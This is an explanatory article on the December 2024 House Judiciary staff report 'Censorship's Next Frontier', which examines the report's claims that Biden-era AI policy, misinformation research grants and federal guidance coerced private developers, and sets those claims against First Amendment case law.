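# "Censorship's Next Frontier": the December 2024 House Judiciary staff report on federal AI policy

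## Who wrote the report, and what it argues

*Censorship's Next Frontier* is a 17-page report that Republican committee staff in the US House of Representatives published on 18 December 2024. They worked for the majority on the Judiciary Committee and on one of its panels, the Select Subcommittee on the Weaponization of the Federal Government. In the report, they argue that the Biden administration was using artificial intelligence (AI) policy to make private companies censor their models, much as it had earlier made social media companies take down posts.

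The House set up the Select Subcommittee on 10 January 2023, by 221 votes to 211, to investigate how executive agencies collect information about citizens and exchange it with private companies. Kevin McCarthy had promised such a panel to the Republican right during his drawn-out election as Speaker. Jim Jordan of Ohio chaired both the subcommittee and the full Judiciary Committee. Stacey Plaskett, the delegate for the US Virgin Islands, was the subcommittee's ranking member (its senior Democrat). Republicans held twelve of its 21 seats.

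The committee chair's staff wrote and released "Censorship's Next Frontier" as an interim staff report. When a House committee issues a formal report, its members vote to adopt it and the minority may attach dissenting views. A staff report needs neither step and binds nobody. This one presents the majority's case, so readers have to look elsewhere for the opposing one.

Two days later the subcommittee released its 17,019-page final report. Transcripts of 99 closed-door interviews and depositions make up most of it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Weaponization committee releases sprawling 17,000-page final report*. The House Judiciary Committee's announcement, *Final Report* (2024), lists five achievements, none of which involves AI. The panel dissolved on 3 January 2025, with Jordan planning to fold its work into the full committee, and Donald Trump took office on 20 January. The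 report on Biden's AI policy came out a month before Biden left office, too late to have much effect on him, so its natural readers were the people about to replace him.

### The earlier reports and the February hearing

The staff based their account of how government pressure works on two years of investigating social media. They set it out most fully in a May 2024 report, which the committee announced as *Weaponization Committee Exposes the Biden White House Censorship Regime in New Report* (2024). They described a months-long White House campaign against Facebook, Google and Amazon, and said that Facebook, YouTube and Amazon had changed their moderation policies in response by the end of 2021. Informal government pressure on a private company to restrict speech is usually called jawboning.

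Jordan had already explained the mechanism at a hearing on 6 February 2024 (House Judiciary Committee, *Hearing on the Weaponization of the Federal Government*, 2024). He said Facebook and YouTube gave way because they needed good relations with the White House on other policy decisions, and added, "We call that coercion." On this account, an official need not make a specific threat, because the company knows what else the government decides and can infer the risk of refusing.

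The subject that day was AI. The staff had just published another interim report, on grants from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds much of the country's basic research. Jordan subpoenaed the foundation within hours, complaining that it "has not produced the highest priority documents", according to the Washington Examiner's *House weaponization panel subpoenas National Science Foundation over misinformation research* (2024). In *Reining in the censorship industrial complex in the age of AI*, Harriet Hageman, a Republican member of the panel, later called the December report a follow-up to the February one.

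Three of the four witnesses gave testimony the majority could use. Katelynn Richardson, a reporter at the Daily Caller News Foundation, had covered the grants since they were announced and described what they paid for. Lee Fang, an independent journalist who co-wrote the "Twitter Files" articles about Twitter's internal documents, testified that AI makes it possible to monitor, flag and censor speech on a scale that was impossible before. Much of his evidence concerned private money. Moderna, for example, had used an AI firm to monitor conversations about vaccines across 150 million websites.

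Greg Lukianoff, who runs the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, focused more on the models than on posts. He feared that a panic over regulation would let a few people decide, in the name of "safety or alignment", which ideas and even which questions AI may handle. He also warned that heavy rules would leave AI in the hands of a few established companies. The December report centres on a similar worry.

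Democrats on the panel spent little time on the grants. Plaskett complained that this was the sixth hearing under the same title, and that the chair had given the minority minimal notice without telling them the topic. Debbie Wasserman Schultz of Florida said the whole subcommittee rested on "a bogus foundation" and had yet to produce real evidence that the government was silencing conservatives. Gerry Connolly of Virginia called the exercise projection. Most of them then turned to what Trump had said he would do in a second term.

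The Democrats' witness, the former ambassador Norman Eisen of the Brookings Institution, came closest to a direct answer. He said officials may tell AI companies about their safety concerns and pay for AI research without violating the First Amendment. He had only had time to skim the grants report, but thought much of its evidence showed legitimate sponsorship of science. Dan Bishop, a North Carolina Republican, objected that talking about Trump implied there was nothing to the issue. His complaint was fair, because the Democrats did not respond to most of the documents Jordan had quoted.

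### The argument and its two threats

The December report argues that federal officials pressed social media companies to remove lawful speech, and that the companies complied. It says AI gives officials a new target, since whoever shapes the models shapes what people can find out and say with them. The administration calls its AI guidance voluntary, but the report argues that a company that depends on the government's goodwill will read it as a threat. It concludes that Congress should keep the executive branch out of decisions about how private developers design their models.

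The opening premise has the strongest support. The subcommittee had internal company emails, including one in which Amazon staff asked whether the administration wanted them to remove books or was more concerned about search results. According to the Washington Examiner, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had also admitted to Jordan that Facebook improperly bent to White House pressure over COVID-19 content. The claim about voluntary guidance is an inference from the social media cases to a new industry. It relies mainly on published policy, such as Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, and guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. A reader could accept the staff's account of Facebook and still want to see similar emails to an AI company before accepting this claim.

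The staff describe two kinds of danger. One, which they call AI-powered censorship, is the use of AI tools to find and suppress people's posts at scale. Unlike a human moderator, who reads one post at a time, a classifier can score every post on a platform as it arrives and in principle block it before anyone sees it. Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, warned at the February hearing that one bureaucrat could censor millions of people at once.

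The other danger is censored AI, in which the developer shapes the model to leave out disfavoured information or views. If the developer filters out training documents that someone has labelled misinformation or bias, the model has little or nothing to draw on when a user asks about their contents. Even if the model has learned the material, the developer can use further training or a filter on its answers to make it refuse or steer towards an approved version. Either way, the omission is hard for users to notice. An incomplete answer can still read smoothly, so users may never learn that there is anything to complain about, as they could if a post of theirs were removed.

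The two dangers need different evidence. For censored AI the staff rely on the federal AI documents. For AI-powered censorship they rely on money.

### The evidence for AI-powered censorship

Most of that money came through Track F, "Trust & Authenticity in Communication Systems", a research track that the foundation opened in 2021 within its Convergence Accelerator programme. According to Richardson, twelve teams received $750,000 each in September 2021, and six of them later received another $5 million each for a second stage. The total of $39 million is consistent with the "nearly $40 million" that The Washington Times (2024) attributed to the House investigators.

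The investigators singled out $13 million for three universities and a software company:

| Recipient | Purpose, as described at the hearing | Award |
|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | WiseDex, a service to help platforms flag misinformation | $750,000 |
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) | Studying whether some groups are more vulnerable to misinformation | $750,000 |
| University of Wisconsin | Course Correct, a dashboard that shows journalists where misinformation is spreading and who is sharing it | $5.75 million |
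| Meedan | Algorithms that scan millions of posts and match them to "misinformation narratives" | $5.75 million |

Richardson added some smaller awards from outside Track F. The University of Washington received $550,000 for language technology to "detect and intervene" in hate speech, including microaggressions. Old Dominion University received $324,000 for a summer camp on detecting disinformation.

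The most damaging quotation came from WiseDex, because the Michigan researchers had used the word "censorship" themselves. In notes for their first presentation to the foundation, they offered to help platforms by "externalizing the difficult responsibility of censorship", a line Jordan read out.

Resnick and Berinsky wrote in *NSF Convergence Accelerator Track F*, their application for second-stage funding, that platforms already have rules against harmful misinformation but enforce them inconsistently. They cited a sample in which Facebook had failed to label 29% of the misinformation in English and 70% of it in Spanish. Their proposed system, WiseDex, would turn vague rules into a large database of specific claims, such as that vaccines suppress the immune response. Published fact-checks, platform reviewers and paid crowd workers would supply suspicious content, and more crowd workers,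 with help from AI, would state the particular claims in it. An expert would assemble the arguments and evidence, and a jury would decide whether each claim met the criteria in the platforms' policies. Other workers would then write search terms in several languages and collect example posts, so that a platform could find matching posts and send them to human reviewers.

Parts of the plan support the staff's concern. The jury would sit outside the platform, which is what "externalizing" meant. The team also planned a matching service that could check every post on a platform, and public report cards grading platforms on enforcement, which would have put some pressure on the lenient ones. But each platform would have chosen which criteria applied to it and what to do about violations, and people were to judge each flagged post. People from platforms, universities and civil society would have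 drawn up the shared list of criteria.

The foundation turned down the project's application for the second stage, according to WiseDex's *Enabling fast, comprehensive misinformation enforcement*. The project ended unfinished in 2023, before Jordan held it up as a warning in February 2024.

MIT's proposal embarrassed the foundation for a different reason: its researchers described rural and indigenous communities, veterans, older adults and military families as unusually susceptible to misinformation campaigns. Jordan also quoted a proposal about people who hold "the Bible and the Constitution as sacred" and would rather read primary sources than trust experts. Eisen protested that the full documents would read differently. Even without that context, though, describing people's beliefs condescendingly is quite different from building a tool that removes their posts. Course Correct and Meedan's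 project are better evidence for the staff, because both reached the second stage and involved software that searches social media for particular claims. Kelly Armstrong, a North Dakota Republican, added that the software company had told the foundation it meant to use its relationships with social media companies.

The staff also accused the foundation of "repeated efforts to hide its actions", as quoted in The College Fix's *NSF paid universities to develop AI censorship tools for social media*. Richardson testified that after she sent in some basic questions, officials devised a media strategy that told research teams to stress the "pro-democracy" nature of their work, and that they later considered taking project videos off YouTube. Jordan said officials had also considered blacklisting conservative media. If the emails read as described, they show that the agency expected the grants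 to look bad, but not that anyone suppressed a post.

Richardson herself reported the foundation's position that it does not engage in censorship or partner directly with social media platforms. Democrats on the House Science Committee, which oversees the agency, responded the next day in *Ranking Members Lofgren, Foushee, and Stevens React to Republican Judiciary Committee Targeting* (2024), published by the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee. They accused Jordan of intimidating scientists and said that researchers, including students, had received death threats from online mobs. Congress did put pressure on researchers. Jordan sent Mike Wagner, a Wisconsin professor, a letter and then a subpoena over Course Correct, according to Inside Higher Ed's *Misinformation research plows ahead—but so do detractors*. The three Democrats defended misinformation research in general but did not address the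 awkward quotations.

Darrell Issa, a California Republican, pressed Fang, one of the majority's own witnesses, to agree that Track F grant money was abridging speech. Fang would say only that "the potential is there", and that it would be censorship if evidence showed the programmes being used that way. Issa replied that there clearly was such evidence, and moved on to another witness.

The staff's remaining federal example is the Global Engagement Center, a State Department office set up to counter foreign propaganda. The subcommittee subpoenaed its records, and in the final report the staff argued that agencies with foreign missions had ended up monitoring domestic political speech. Fang described the same change at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which he said had gone from countering foreign influence to flagging Americans' posts. He said the agency once lobbied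 Twitter, based on an inaccurate tip, to restrict a New York Times reporter's tweet about a delayed vote count. This is a serious charge, but it is about agencies exceeding their missions, and it would be about as strong or weak if they had used no AI.

Both sources of money ended soon after the report. Congress let the Center's authority lapse on 23 December 2024, five days after publication, and under the Trump administration the foundation began terminating awards for misinformation research, as MeriTalk reported.

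## The federal AI documents the report calls coercive

The staff base their argument about AI censorship on a timeline of Biden-era federal documents. Most were guidance that companies did not have to follow, though one section of Executive Order 14110 did require AI developers to report to the government on their largest models. Nearly all the wording on bias and misinformation comes from the guidance, so the staff's argument depends on what officials suggested there and how free companies were to ignore it.

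### NIST on bias and misinformation

NIST published its *AI Risk Management Framework* in January 2023. Congress had ordered it two years earlier, in a law that named bias as one of the subjects to cover, so the topic predates the Biden administration. More than 240 organisations contributed to the framework over 18 months, and NIST describes it as "intended for voluntary use".

The staff singled out the phrase "harmful bias". NIST says trustworthy systems should be "fair with their harmful biases managed", but it also lists other concerns, including reliability, security and privacy. Its supplement on generative AI, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), usually called the Generative AI Profile, gives examples of such bias. Image generators asked for CEOs, doctors, lawyers or judges show too few women, racial minorities and disabled people. Language models may also work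 less well in some dialects or in languages other than English.

A developer can make a model work as well in Spanish as in English without excluding anyone's views. But the staff have a point about changing who appears in a picture of a judge, because the developer is then deciding what the picture should convey. NIST conceded in a footnote that it can be hard to choose a baseline for comparing groups, so people may disagree about when a disparity is a harm. However, NIST's examples of bias do not include political opinion.

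The profile's link to speech is closest in its long list of suggested actions. The staff cite pages 28 and 40 on misinformation, and some other items concern what a model can tell its users. In the wording below, "GAI" means generative AI, "CBRN" means chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and "NCII" means sexual imagery shared without consent.

| Page | NIST's wording | What a developer would do |
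|---|---|---|
| 25 | "fact-checking techniques to verify the accuracy and veracity of information" | Check the model's output, especially when it draws on several sources or unknown ones |
| 28 | "identify patterns associated with misinformation or manipulation" | Use tools that trace where digital content came from and verify its signatures |
| 40 | "mitigate biases in the generated content" | Re-sample the data, re-rank the output or train the model further |
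| 40 | "analyze GAI output for harmful content, potential misinformation, and CBRN-related or NCII content" | Review what the model produces |
| 43 | "prevent the generation of inappropriate, harmful, false, illegal, or violent content" | Put filters on prompts and answers |

The quotation from page 28 is much less persuasive in context. The full item is about software for analysing "content provenance", which is the record of where a picture, recording or text came from and who altered it. A company that followed the advice would look for doctored videos, and could do so without taking a position on vaccines or elections. NIST's working group had limited itself to four topics, including provenance, so the term appears throughout the list.

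Page 40 is better evidence for the staff, because it concerns the model's own output. NIST uses "misinformation" to mean false, inaccurate or misleading content that someone produces or spreads unintentionally. It is particularly concerned with what it calls confabulation, such as when a model confidently invents a court case. Catching that is ordinary quality control, but the item covers more than invented facts. On a disputed question, someone has to decide which answer is false, and NIST does not specify who.

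On page 43, in stronger wording that the staff did not cite, NIST suggests that developers block false content as well as check for it, and groups it with illegal and violent content. Many false statements are lawful, so such a filter could easily remove lawful speech. Two pages earlier, NIST suggests using feedback to detect shifts in a model's "alignment with community and societal values", without explaining whose values it means. But it also lists filtering hate speech from training data among the possible sources of bias that developers should review, so it did not treat filtering as harmless.

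All of these are suggestions. NIST is not a regulator, and it had no penalty for a company that ignored them.

### The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* in 2022, eight weeks before ChatGPT came out. Most of it is about software that makes decisions about people. The staff quote its principle that developers and users of automated systems "should take proactive and continuous measures" against algorithmic discrimination, which means unjustified differences in how these systems treat or affect people in legally protected groups.

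Under the office's measures, a developer would carry out an "equity assessment" at the design stage, reviewing the data, its historical context and the system's social goals for possible discrimination. The developer would consider groups including Black and Latino people, religious minorities, LGBTQI+ people, disabled people and people in rural areas. Testers would then compare the system's results across groups, before and after release. If they found a disparity, the developer would document it and justify any continued use of the system. If the disparity could lead to discrimination or real harm, the developer would change the data or choose a different model, and if that failed, would reconsider using the system at all.

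These steps have little to do with speech when they are applied to a mortgage model. The Biden White House's *Examples of Automated Systems* covers parole risk scores, tenant screening, hiring software and credit scoring, but it also covers automated content moderation, and the office named freedom of speech among the rights to protect. One of its cautionary examples is a tool that scored "I'm a Jew" as a negative statement and "I'm a Christian" as a positive one. The office warned that such a tool could lead platforms to block comments like "I'm gay" before they appeared, which is a form of what the staff call AI-powered censorship.

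Another example better supports the staff's argument. The office objected that searches for "Black girls" returned mostly sexualised results rather than role models, toys or activities. Few people would defend those results, but the complaint is about which information a search engine shows first, and a regulator could apply the same reasoning to a chatbot's answers.

The office wrote that the Blueprint "is non-binding and does not constitute U.S. government policy", but some of the document's advice is more forceful than that suggests. The Blueprint advises developers to test every automated system for discrimination "before it can be sold or used", and to protect underserved groups even where the law does not clearly do so.

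Arnold & Porter's legal analysis, *The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), predicted that executive and independent agencies would likely follow the Blueprint's lead. A year later, Biden cited the Blueprint in Executive Order 14110 as one of the steps his administration would build on. The disclaimer was legally accurate, but companies had good reason to read the Blueprint as a guide to future policy.

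### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. The text, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), fills 36 pages, most of them instructions to federal agencies. AGORA, a database of AI policy, classifies the order as applying mainly to government in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. In section 4.1(a), for example, which placed no obligations on companies, Biden gave NIST 270 days to write guidelines on safe AI and on red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. The Generative AI Profile was one result.

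In section 4.2(a) of his executive order, Biden told the Commerce Department to require reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". He defined this as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that is good at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. His examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, carrying out powerful cyberattacks and escaping human control through deception.

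Companies had to report their training plans, who held the model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs), and how they protected both from theft or tampering. They also had to report the results of red-team tests and any measures taken to meet safety objectives. Owners of very large computing clusters had to disclose the clusters' locations and computing power.

Until Commerce set its own criteria, the duty covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. It also covered computing clusters that could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would take about 12 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. No publicly known model had used that much computing when Biden signed the order, so he was aiming at the few companies building the next generation of models.

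Biden relied for authority on the Defense Production Act, which the Mercatus Center describes as a Cold War-era law giving presidents powers to ensure the nation's defence. Using it to demand ongoing reports about software was contentious. The Mercatus Center also says the section imposed testing requirements, but the text is less clear. Until NIST issued its guidance on red-teaming, companies had to report only the tests they had chosen to run.

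Two phrases in the order could apply to speech. Its definition of red-teaming includes looking for "harmful or discriminatory outputs", and one of the topics for early reports was the use of software "to influence real or virtual events", which an official could read as covering propaganda. A company might therefore have had to tell the government whether its model did these things and how it had responded. The order did not require the company to change the model, but a company that must describe its safety measures to officials has some reason to adopt ones they will like.

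In Section 7.1(a), Biden told the Attorney General to support agencies in enforcing existing federal laws against discrimination involving AI. The head of the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division had 90 days to call a meeting of federal civil rights offices on how to use their powers against algorithmic discrimination. The department would also consider training state and local prosecutors. None of this created a new offence. The section is about criminal justice, and the sections around it cover public benefits, hiring, housing and credit. Biden promised "rigorous regulation" in the order's statement of principles, but civil rights law applies much more readily to a rejected loan application than to an opinion in a chatbot's answer.

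Section 4.3(a) shows most clearly that Biden planned to make part of NIST's voluntary framework mandatory. Homeland Security had to work the framework into safety guidelines for owners of critical infrastructure. White House officials then had 240 days to coordinate steps to "mandate such guidelines, or appropriate portions thereof". The plan mainly concerned services such as electricity and water, although the official list of critical sectors also includes communications and information technology. Homeland Security published its guidelines in April 2024, so the deadline fell in late December, about a month before Biden left office.

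### The US AI Safety Institute as a "gatekeeper"

In November 2023, the administration announced the US AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST that would test advanced models and write guidance. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that gave the institute access to their major new models before and after release. The institute would study the risks with the companies and suggest safety improvements.

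The staff see these voluntary tests as a step towards making the government a "gatekeeper" for AI. Two later events support this view. In an October 2024 national security memorandum, Biden made the institute the government's main point of contact for AI developers and told it to seek voluntary tests of at least two leading models within 180 days. In November the institute set up a task force on national security risks with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, among others. If every leading company submits its models to the institute, testing may become hard to refuse.

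The institute was not a gatekeeper, because it could not license a model, fine a developer or delay a release. Under the memorandum, even the two tests depended on the companies' cooperation. Trump has since ordered officials to design a similar system. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers could voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' early access to their most advanced models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes this arrangement as stopping short of licensing.

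The tests had little to do with lawful speech. In the memorandum, Biden asked for tests covering cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and models that could act maliciously on their own. The task force covered similar threats, along with nuclear security, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

The institute's published results match those lists. The institute and its British counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on biology, cyberattacks and software development, and on how well its safeguards resisted attempts to get around them. They also tested OpenAI's o1 model in the same three areas and published the results on 18 December 2024, the same day as the House report.

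Biden's memorandum did leave the institute room to expand. It allowed the institute to test for other risks it identified, and called for guidance on social harms such as the use of models to harass or impersonate people. A later administration could have stretched either provision to cover misinformation.

However, the staff rely on one line from a British government press release to link the institute to misinformation. Britain gave its own institute a wider brief. When the government launched it in November 2023, it said the institute would examine social harms including bias and misinformation. The American institute worked closely with the British one but did not necessarily share its whole agenda. An American test or guideline on misinformation would have been much better evidence. The staff already had something closer to that in the Generative AI Profile, which came from the institute's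 parent agency.

### The EU AI Act and foreign cooperation

The staff also argue that Biden officials were importing the European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024. Unlike the American guidance, the Act binds companies and carries large fines. It bans some uses of AI, such as social scoring, and sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, credit and policing. Developers of general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of their training data.

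Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of Biden's reporting threshold. The Act's explanatory text lists the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content as a possible systemic risk. An American law with that wording would raise the problem the staff describe, since much false or discriminatory speech is lawful in the United States.

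The report cites cooperation between American and European officials, but their 2024 joint statements on AI did not commit the US to adopting the EU AI Act. In April, officials promised to work together on ways to evaluate models. In July, American and European competition authorities set out shared concerns about AI markets and said their decisions would remain sovereign and independent.

In September 2024, the US also signed an AI convention drawn up by the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. Countries that join promise to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but they have considerable freedom in how they apply this to private companies. Biden left office without ratifying the convention, so it never bound the US.

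The international network of AI safety institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024, is more directly connected to speech. Its members, including the US and the EU, announced more than $11 million for research on the risks of synthetic content, such as deepfakes. They also agreed to share testing methods and tried out a joint test, but no member gained authority over another's companies.

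The Act puts more pressure on American developers than any of these arrangements, because it applies to models sold in the EU wherever the developer is based. If a company builds one model for both markets, European rules may shape what Americans use even if federal officials never cooperate with the EU.

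## Does the evidence show coercion?

The First Amendment restricts the government, so a company that chooses to make its own chatbot cautious does not violate the Constitution. Officials may also ask a company to change its product, or criticise it in public. To show a violation, the staff need evidence that officials went further. The Supreme Court distinguished persuasion from coercion in a 1963 case and again in a 2024 case. A month later, in a third case, it explained how closely a plaintiff must connect official pressure to a company's decision. The staff cite none of these cases, although the first two would have helped them.

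### Persuasion and threats

The Supreme Court's *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963) concerned a Rhode Island commission that sent out notices, on official stationery, listing publications it considered unfit for readers under 18. Max Silverstein & Sons, which distributed four New York publishers' paperbacks across most of the state, received at least 35 notices. The commission could not ban a book or prosecute anyone, but it asked for the firm's "cooperation" and usually mentioned its duty to recommend prosecutions to the attorney general. It also sent the lists to the police, and an officer usually visited Silverstein soon afterwards to ask what the firm had done. Silverstein stopped filling orders for the listed publications and collected the unsold copies from shops.

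Rhode Island argued that the commission was only giving advice. The Supreme Court said it would be naive to believe this. Silverstein could have ignored the notices without breaking any law, but people "do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats", so his compliance was not voluntary. By the same reasoning, an AI policy can be coercive even if officials call it "voluntary", which is the staff's central point.

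The more recent case involved Maria Vullo, who ran New York's Department of Financial Services. The National Rifle Association (NRA) alleged that she met executives of the insurer Lloyd's in February 2018 and raised technical violations unrelated to the NRA. She allegedly said she would be less interested in pursuing them if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups, and Lloyd's agreed.

In *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024), the NRA alleged that a New York financial regulator had pressured insurers and banks to cut ties with it because of its gun advocacy. The Supreme Court held unanimously that this would violate the First Amendment if true. Officials may condemn a group as forcefully as they like, but they may not use their office to punish or suppress speech. They cross that line if a reasonable person would take their words, in context, as a threat of official action.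 Judges consider the official's authority, the wording and tone, any mention of consequences, and how the recipient reacted, and no single factor is decisive. The threat can be implicit, and a promise to overlook violations can be just as coercive.

Two justices added opinions, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *Unanimous First Amendment Victory for the NRA (Represented by the ACLU)* summarises. Neil Gorsuch did not want courts to turn those considerations into a formal test. Ketanji Brown Jackson distinguished between stopping speech directly, as when an official makes a bookshop drop a book, and punishing a speaker by scaring off its insurers. An official's threat to a developer over its chatbot's answers would be closer to stopping speech directly.

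Vullo had also sent companies letters headed "Guidance" that "encouraged" them to review their ties with the NRA. An appeals court found the tone even-handed. The Supreme Court read the letters alongside the alleged private meeting with Lloyd's and decided they strengthened the NRA's claim. The staff could have used this to argue that NIST's mild wording does not make its guidance harmless. They would still have needed evidence of something like that meeting. NIST also could not investigate or fine the companies it advised, as Vullo could.

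The NRA never proved its allegations at trial. In 2025 the appeals court dismissed the suit because Vullo had qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless the law was already clear.

### Connecting the pressure to the result

In the Supreme Court case *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users accused dozens of federal officials of making platforms suppress posts about COVID-19 and elections. Their evidence included a message in which a White House official, unhappy with Facebook, wrote that "we have been considering our options on what to do about it." White House spokespeople had also publicly raised possible changes to antitrust law and to Section 230, which shields platforms from liability for what users post.

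The plaintiffs lost 6–3 at the Supreme Court because they had not shown standing, the right to bring the case. The Court required them to show that a particular official had pressed a particular platform about a particular topic, and that the platform had then suppressed a particular plaintiff's posts on that topic. For the most part, they could not. Facebook, for example, had announced stricter rules on COVID-19 misinformation in early February 2021, before White House officials began communicating with it. Platforms also told the White House several times that posts it had flagged did not break their rules. In *Justices side with Biden over government's influence on social media content moderation*, Howe highlights the majority's objection that there was no "concrete link" between the restrictions and what officials did.

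Because the plaintiffs wanted an order against future pressure, they also had to show that more pressure was likely. Jill Hines, a healthcare activist, had the best evidence about the past, but the White House's intense exchanges with platforms had largely died down by the time she sued in 2022. The Court noted that tracing her past injuries to officials would have been "the whole ball game" if she had been asking for compensation.

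The ruling did not clear the Biden administration, because the majority said in a footnote that it had not reached the merits. Samuel Alito, writing for the three dissenters, considered the pressure subtler than Vullo's but no less coercive. However, the majority also said that many of the trial judge's factual findings appeared to be clearly wrong. For example, the judge had described a "streamlined process for censorship requests" at Twitter, which was actually a portal that Twitter mentioned after the White House asked it to remove an account impersonating Biden's granddaughter. So although the staff had good evidence of pressure on social media companies, they could not treat coercion there as settled and extend that conclusion to AI.

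A chatbot user would find it even harder to sue than Hines, who could at least point to posts that Facebook had restricted. A user who received a bland or incomplete answer would have to show what the model would otherwise have written, and that an official caused the difference. A developer would be in a much better position to sue, because it would know who had contacted it and what it had changed.

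### How the Missouri case ended

The Missouri case returned to the trial court, and Trump's Justice Department settled it in March 2026. For ten years, the *Consent Decree* from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana bars the Surgeon General, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency from threatening platforms to make them suppress protected speech, and from dictating or vetoing moderation decisions. Particle News reported that Judge Terry Doughty had approved the terms.

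The decree covers only the plaintiffs' own posts on five platforms (Facebook, Instagram, X, LinkedIn and YouTube). Officials can still give platforms information and say that a post is wrong, as long as they do not make threats. Some of the platforms' owners, such as Google and Meta, also develop AI, but the decree does not cover their models.

In paragraph 17 of the Missouri v. Biden settlement, the parties agreed that the decree is not to be read as an admission about the facts or the law, except where the text explicitly says otherwise. The introduction accuses the Biden administration of censorship by quoting one of Trump's executive orders. Republicans nonetheless presented the settlement as proof. The Office of Senator Eric Schmitt said in *Schmitt Celebrates Historic First Amendment Victory in Landmark Missouri V. Biden Case* (2026) that the settlement "concludes" that the government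 censored Americans. Hageman called officials' conduct "pretty blatant", as McFarland reported in *Biden-Era Social Media Censorship Lawsuit Ends; Hageman* (2026).

In *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don't—Establish*, DiResta (2026) argues that the Justice Department had stopped being a real opponent by then, since both sides wanted an official document endorsing the same story. DiResta is a disinformation researcher whose work Jordan's panel had attacked, so she has a stake in this, but the text of the decree supports her main point. Techdirt's *The Missouri v. Biden 'Settlement' Is A Fake Victory* was harsher, though it noted that the Washington Post's editorial board had welcomed the decree as a "forceful affirmation of First Amendment principles".

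The State Department then settled a related suit in April with two conservative news outlets and Texas over the Global Engagement Center, the office the staff had linked to AI-powered censorship. According to DiResta, the department agreed not to fund or promote tools meant to suppress or "fact-check" Americans' protected speech. It can still support tools that check whether foreign content is authentic. In May the Department of Justice (2026) announced a settlement in *Berenson v. Biden*, another suit about social media. The government chose to settle both suits, so no court decided whether the Biden administration had coerced anyone.

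### Is a model's design protected speech?

The staff make one constitutional argument, taken from Lukianoff's group, the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE). The argument is that developers express themselves when they choose training data and shape a model's outputs, so the First Amendment protects those choices.

The argument is plausible, but courts have not settled it. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards. A developer seems to do something similar when it decides what its chatbot should say about abortion. But the majority did not address feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked in a concurrence whether the same protection applies when a company leaves the decisions to AI. In May 2025 a federal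 judge in Florida, Anne Conway, declined at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. A mother brought that case after her son's suicide, and the parties later settled.

FIRE's principle also protects choices that the staff dislike. If Google wants its image generator to draw a diverse group of judges, or its chatbot to avoid political jokes, that is Google's expression too. Such a model might be biased or annoying, but there would be no First Amendment violation unless the government had forced the choice on Google. FIRE's principle therefore makes the evidence of coercion more important.

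### The voluntary commitments

The commitments that the White House negotiated with AI companies are the most likely place to find evidence of coercion. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI joined in July 2023, eight more companies followed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

Most of the promises were about security and openness. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) lists testing before release, sharing information about risks and investing in cybersecurity. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) notes that some commitments called for outside oversight of commercial systems. The companies also agreed to develop ways to label AI-generated content.

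On bias, KSL's *Top AI developers commit to security testing, clear labeling of AI-generated content* describes a promise to prioritise research into harms including discrimination and breaches of privacy. The White House went a little further in its fact sheet, where it said the companies would release AI that mitigates these dangers. The detailed text also listed bias and discrimination among the subjects for testing. These passages give the staff evidence of a connection between the White House and the content of a model's answers, but they do not specify what a company should change or mention political views.

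The December report omits the best evidence of a threat. Jeff Zients, Biden's chief of staff, told NPR, "We will use every lever that we have in the federal government" to enforce the commitments. Jordan quoted the remark in his March 2025 letters to AI companies, and it appears in NPR's story, which WFDD and Michigan Public (2023) carried. In the next sentence, Zients said that "we do need legislation". The reporter noted that the White House had no exact outline for holding companies to their promises, and Public Radio Tulsa's *Biden and tech leaders announce commitments to manage artificial intelligence* (2023) also reported that the voluntary agreements were limited in what they could achieve.

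The line was evidently prepared, because Zients used almost the same phrase with Axios (2023) that day, speaking of "pulling every lever of the federal government to regulate and take action" and of working with Congress.

"Enforce" is an odd word for voluntary promises, since there is nothing to enforce if a company can leave whenever it likes. Zients did not say which levers he meant. A nervous executive might well think of antitrust cases, government contracts or export licences, and under *Vullo* the remark could be coercive even though Zients named none of them. He could also have meant something innocent, since the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and breaking a public promise may count as deception.

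The first seven companies had already agreed when the interviews appeared, so the remark cannot be why they signed, though it could have influenced how seriously they took their promises. The other nine signed afterwards and could have taken the remark into account.

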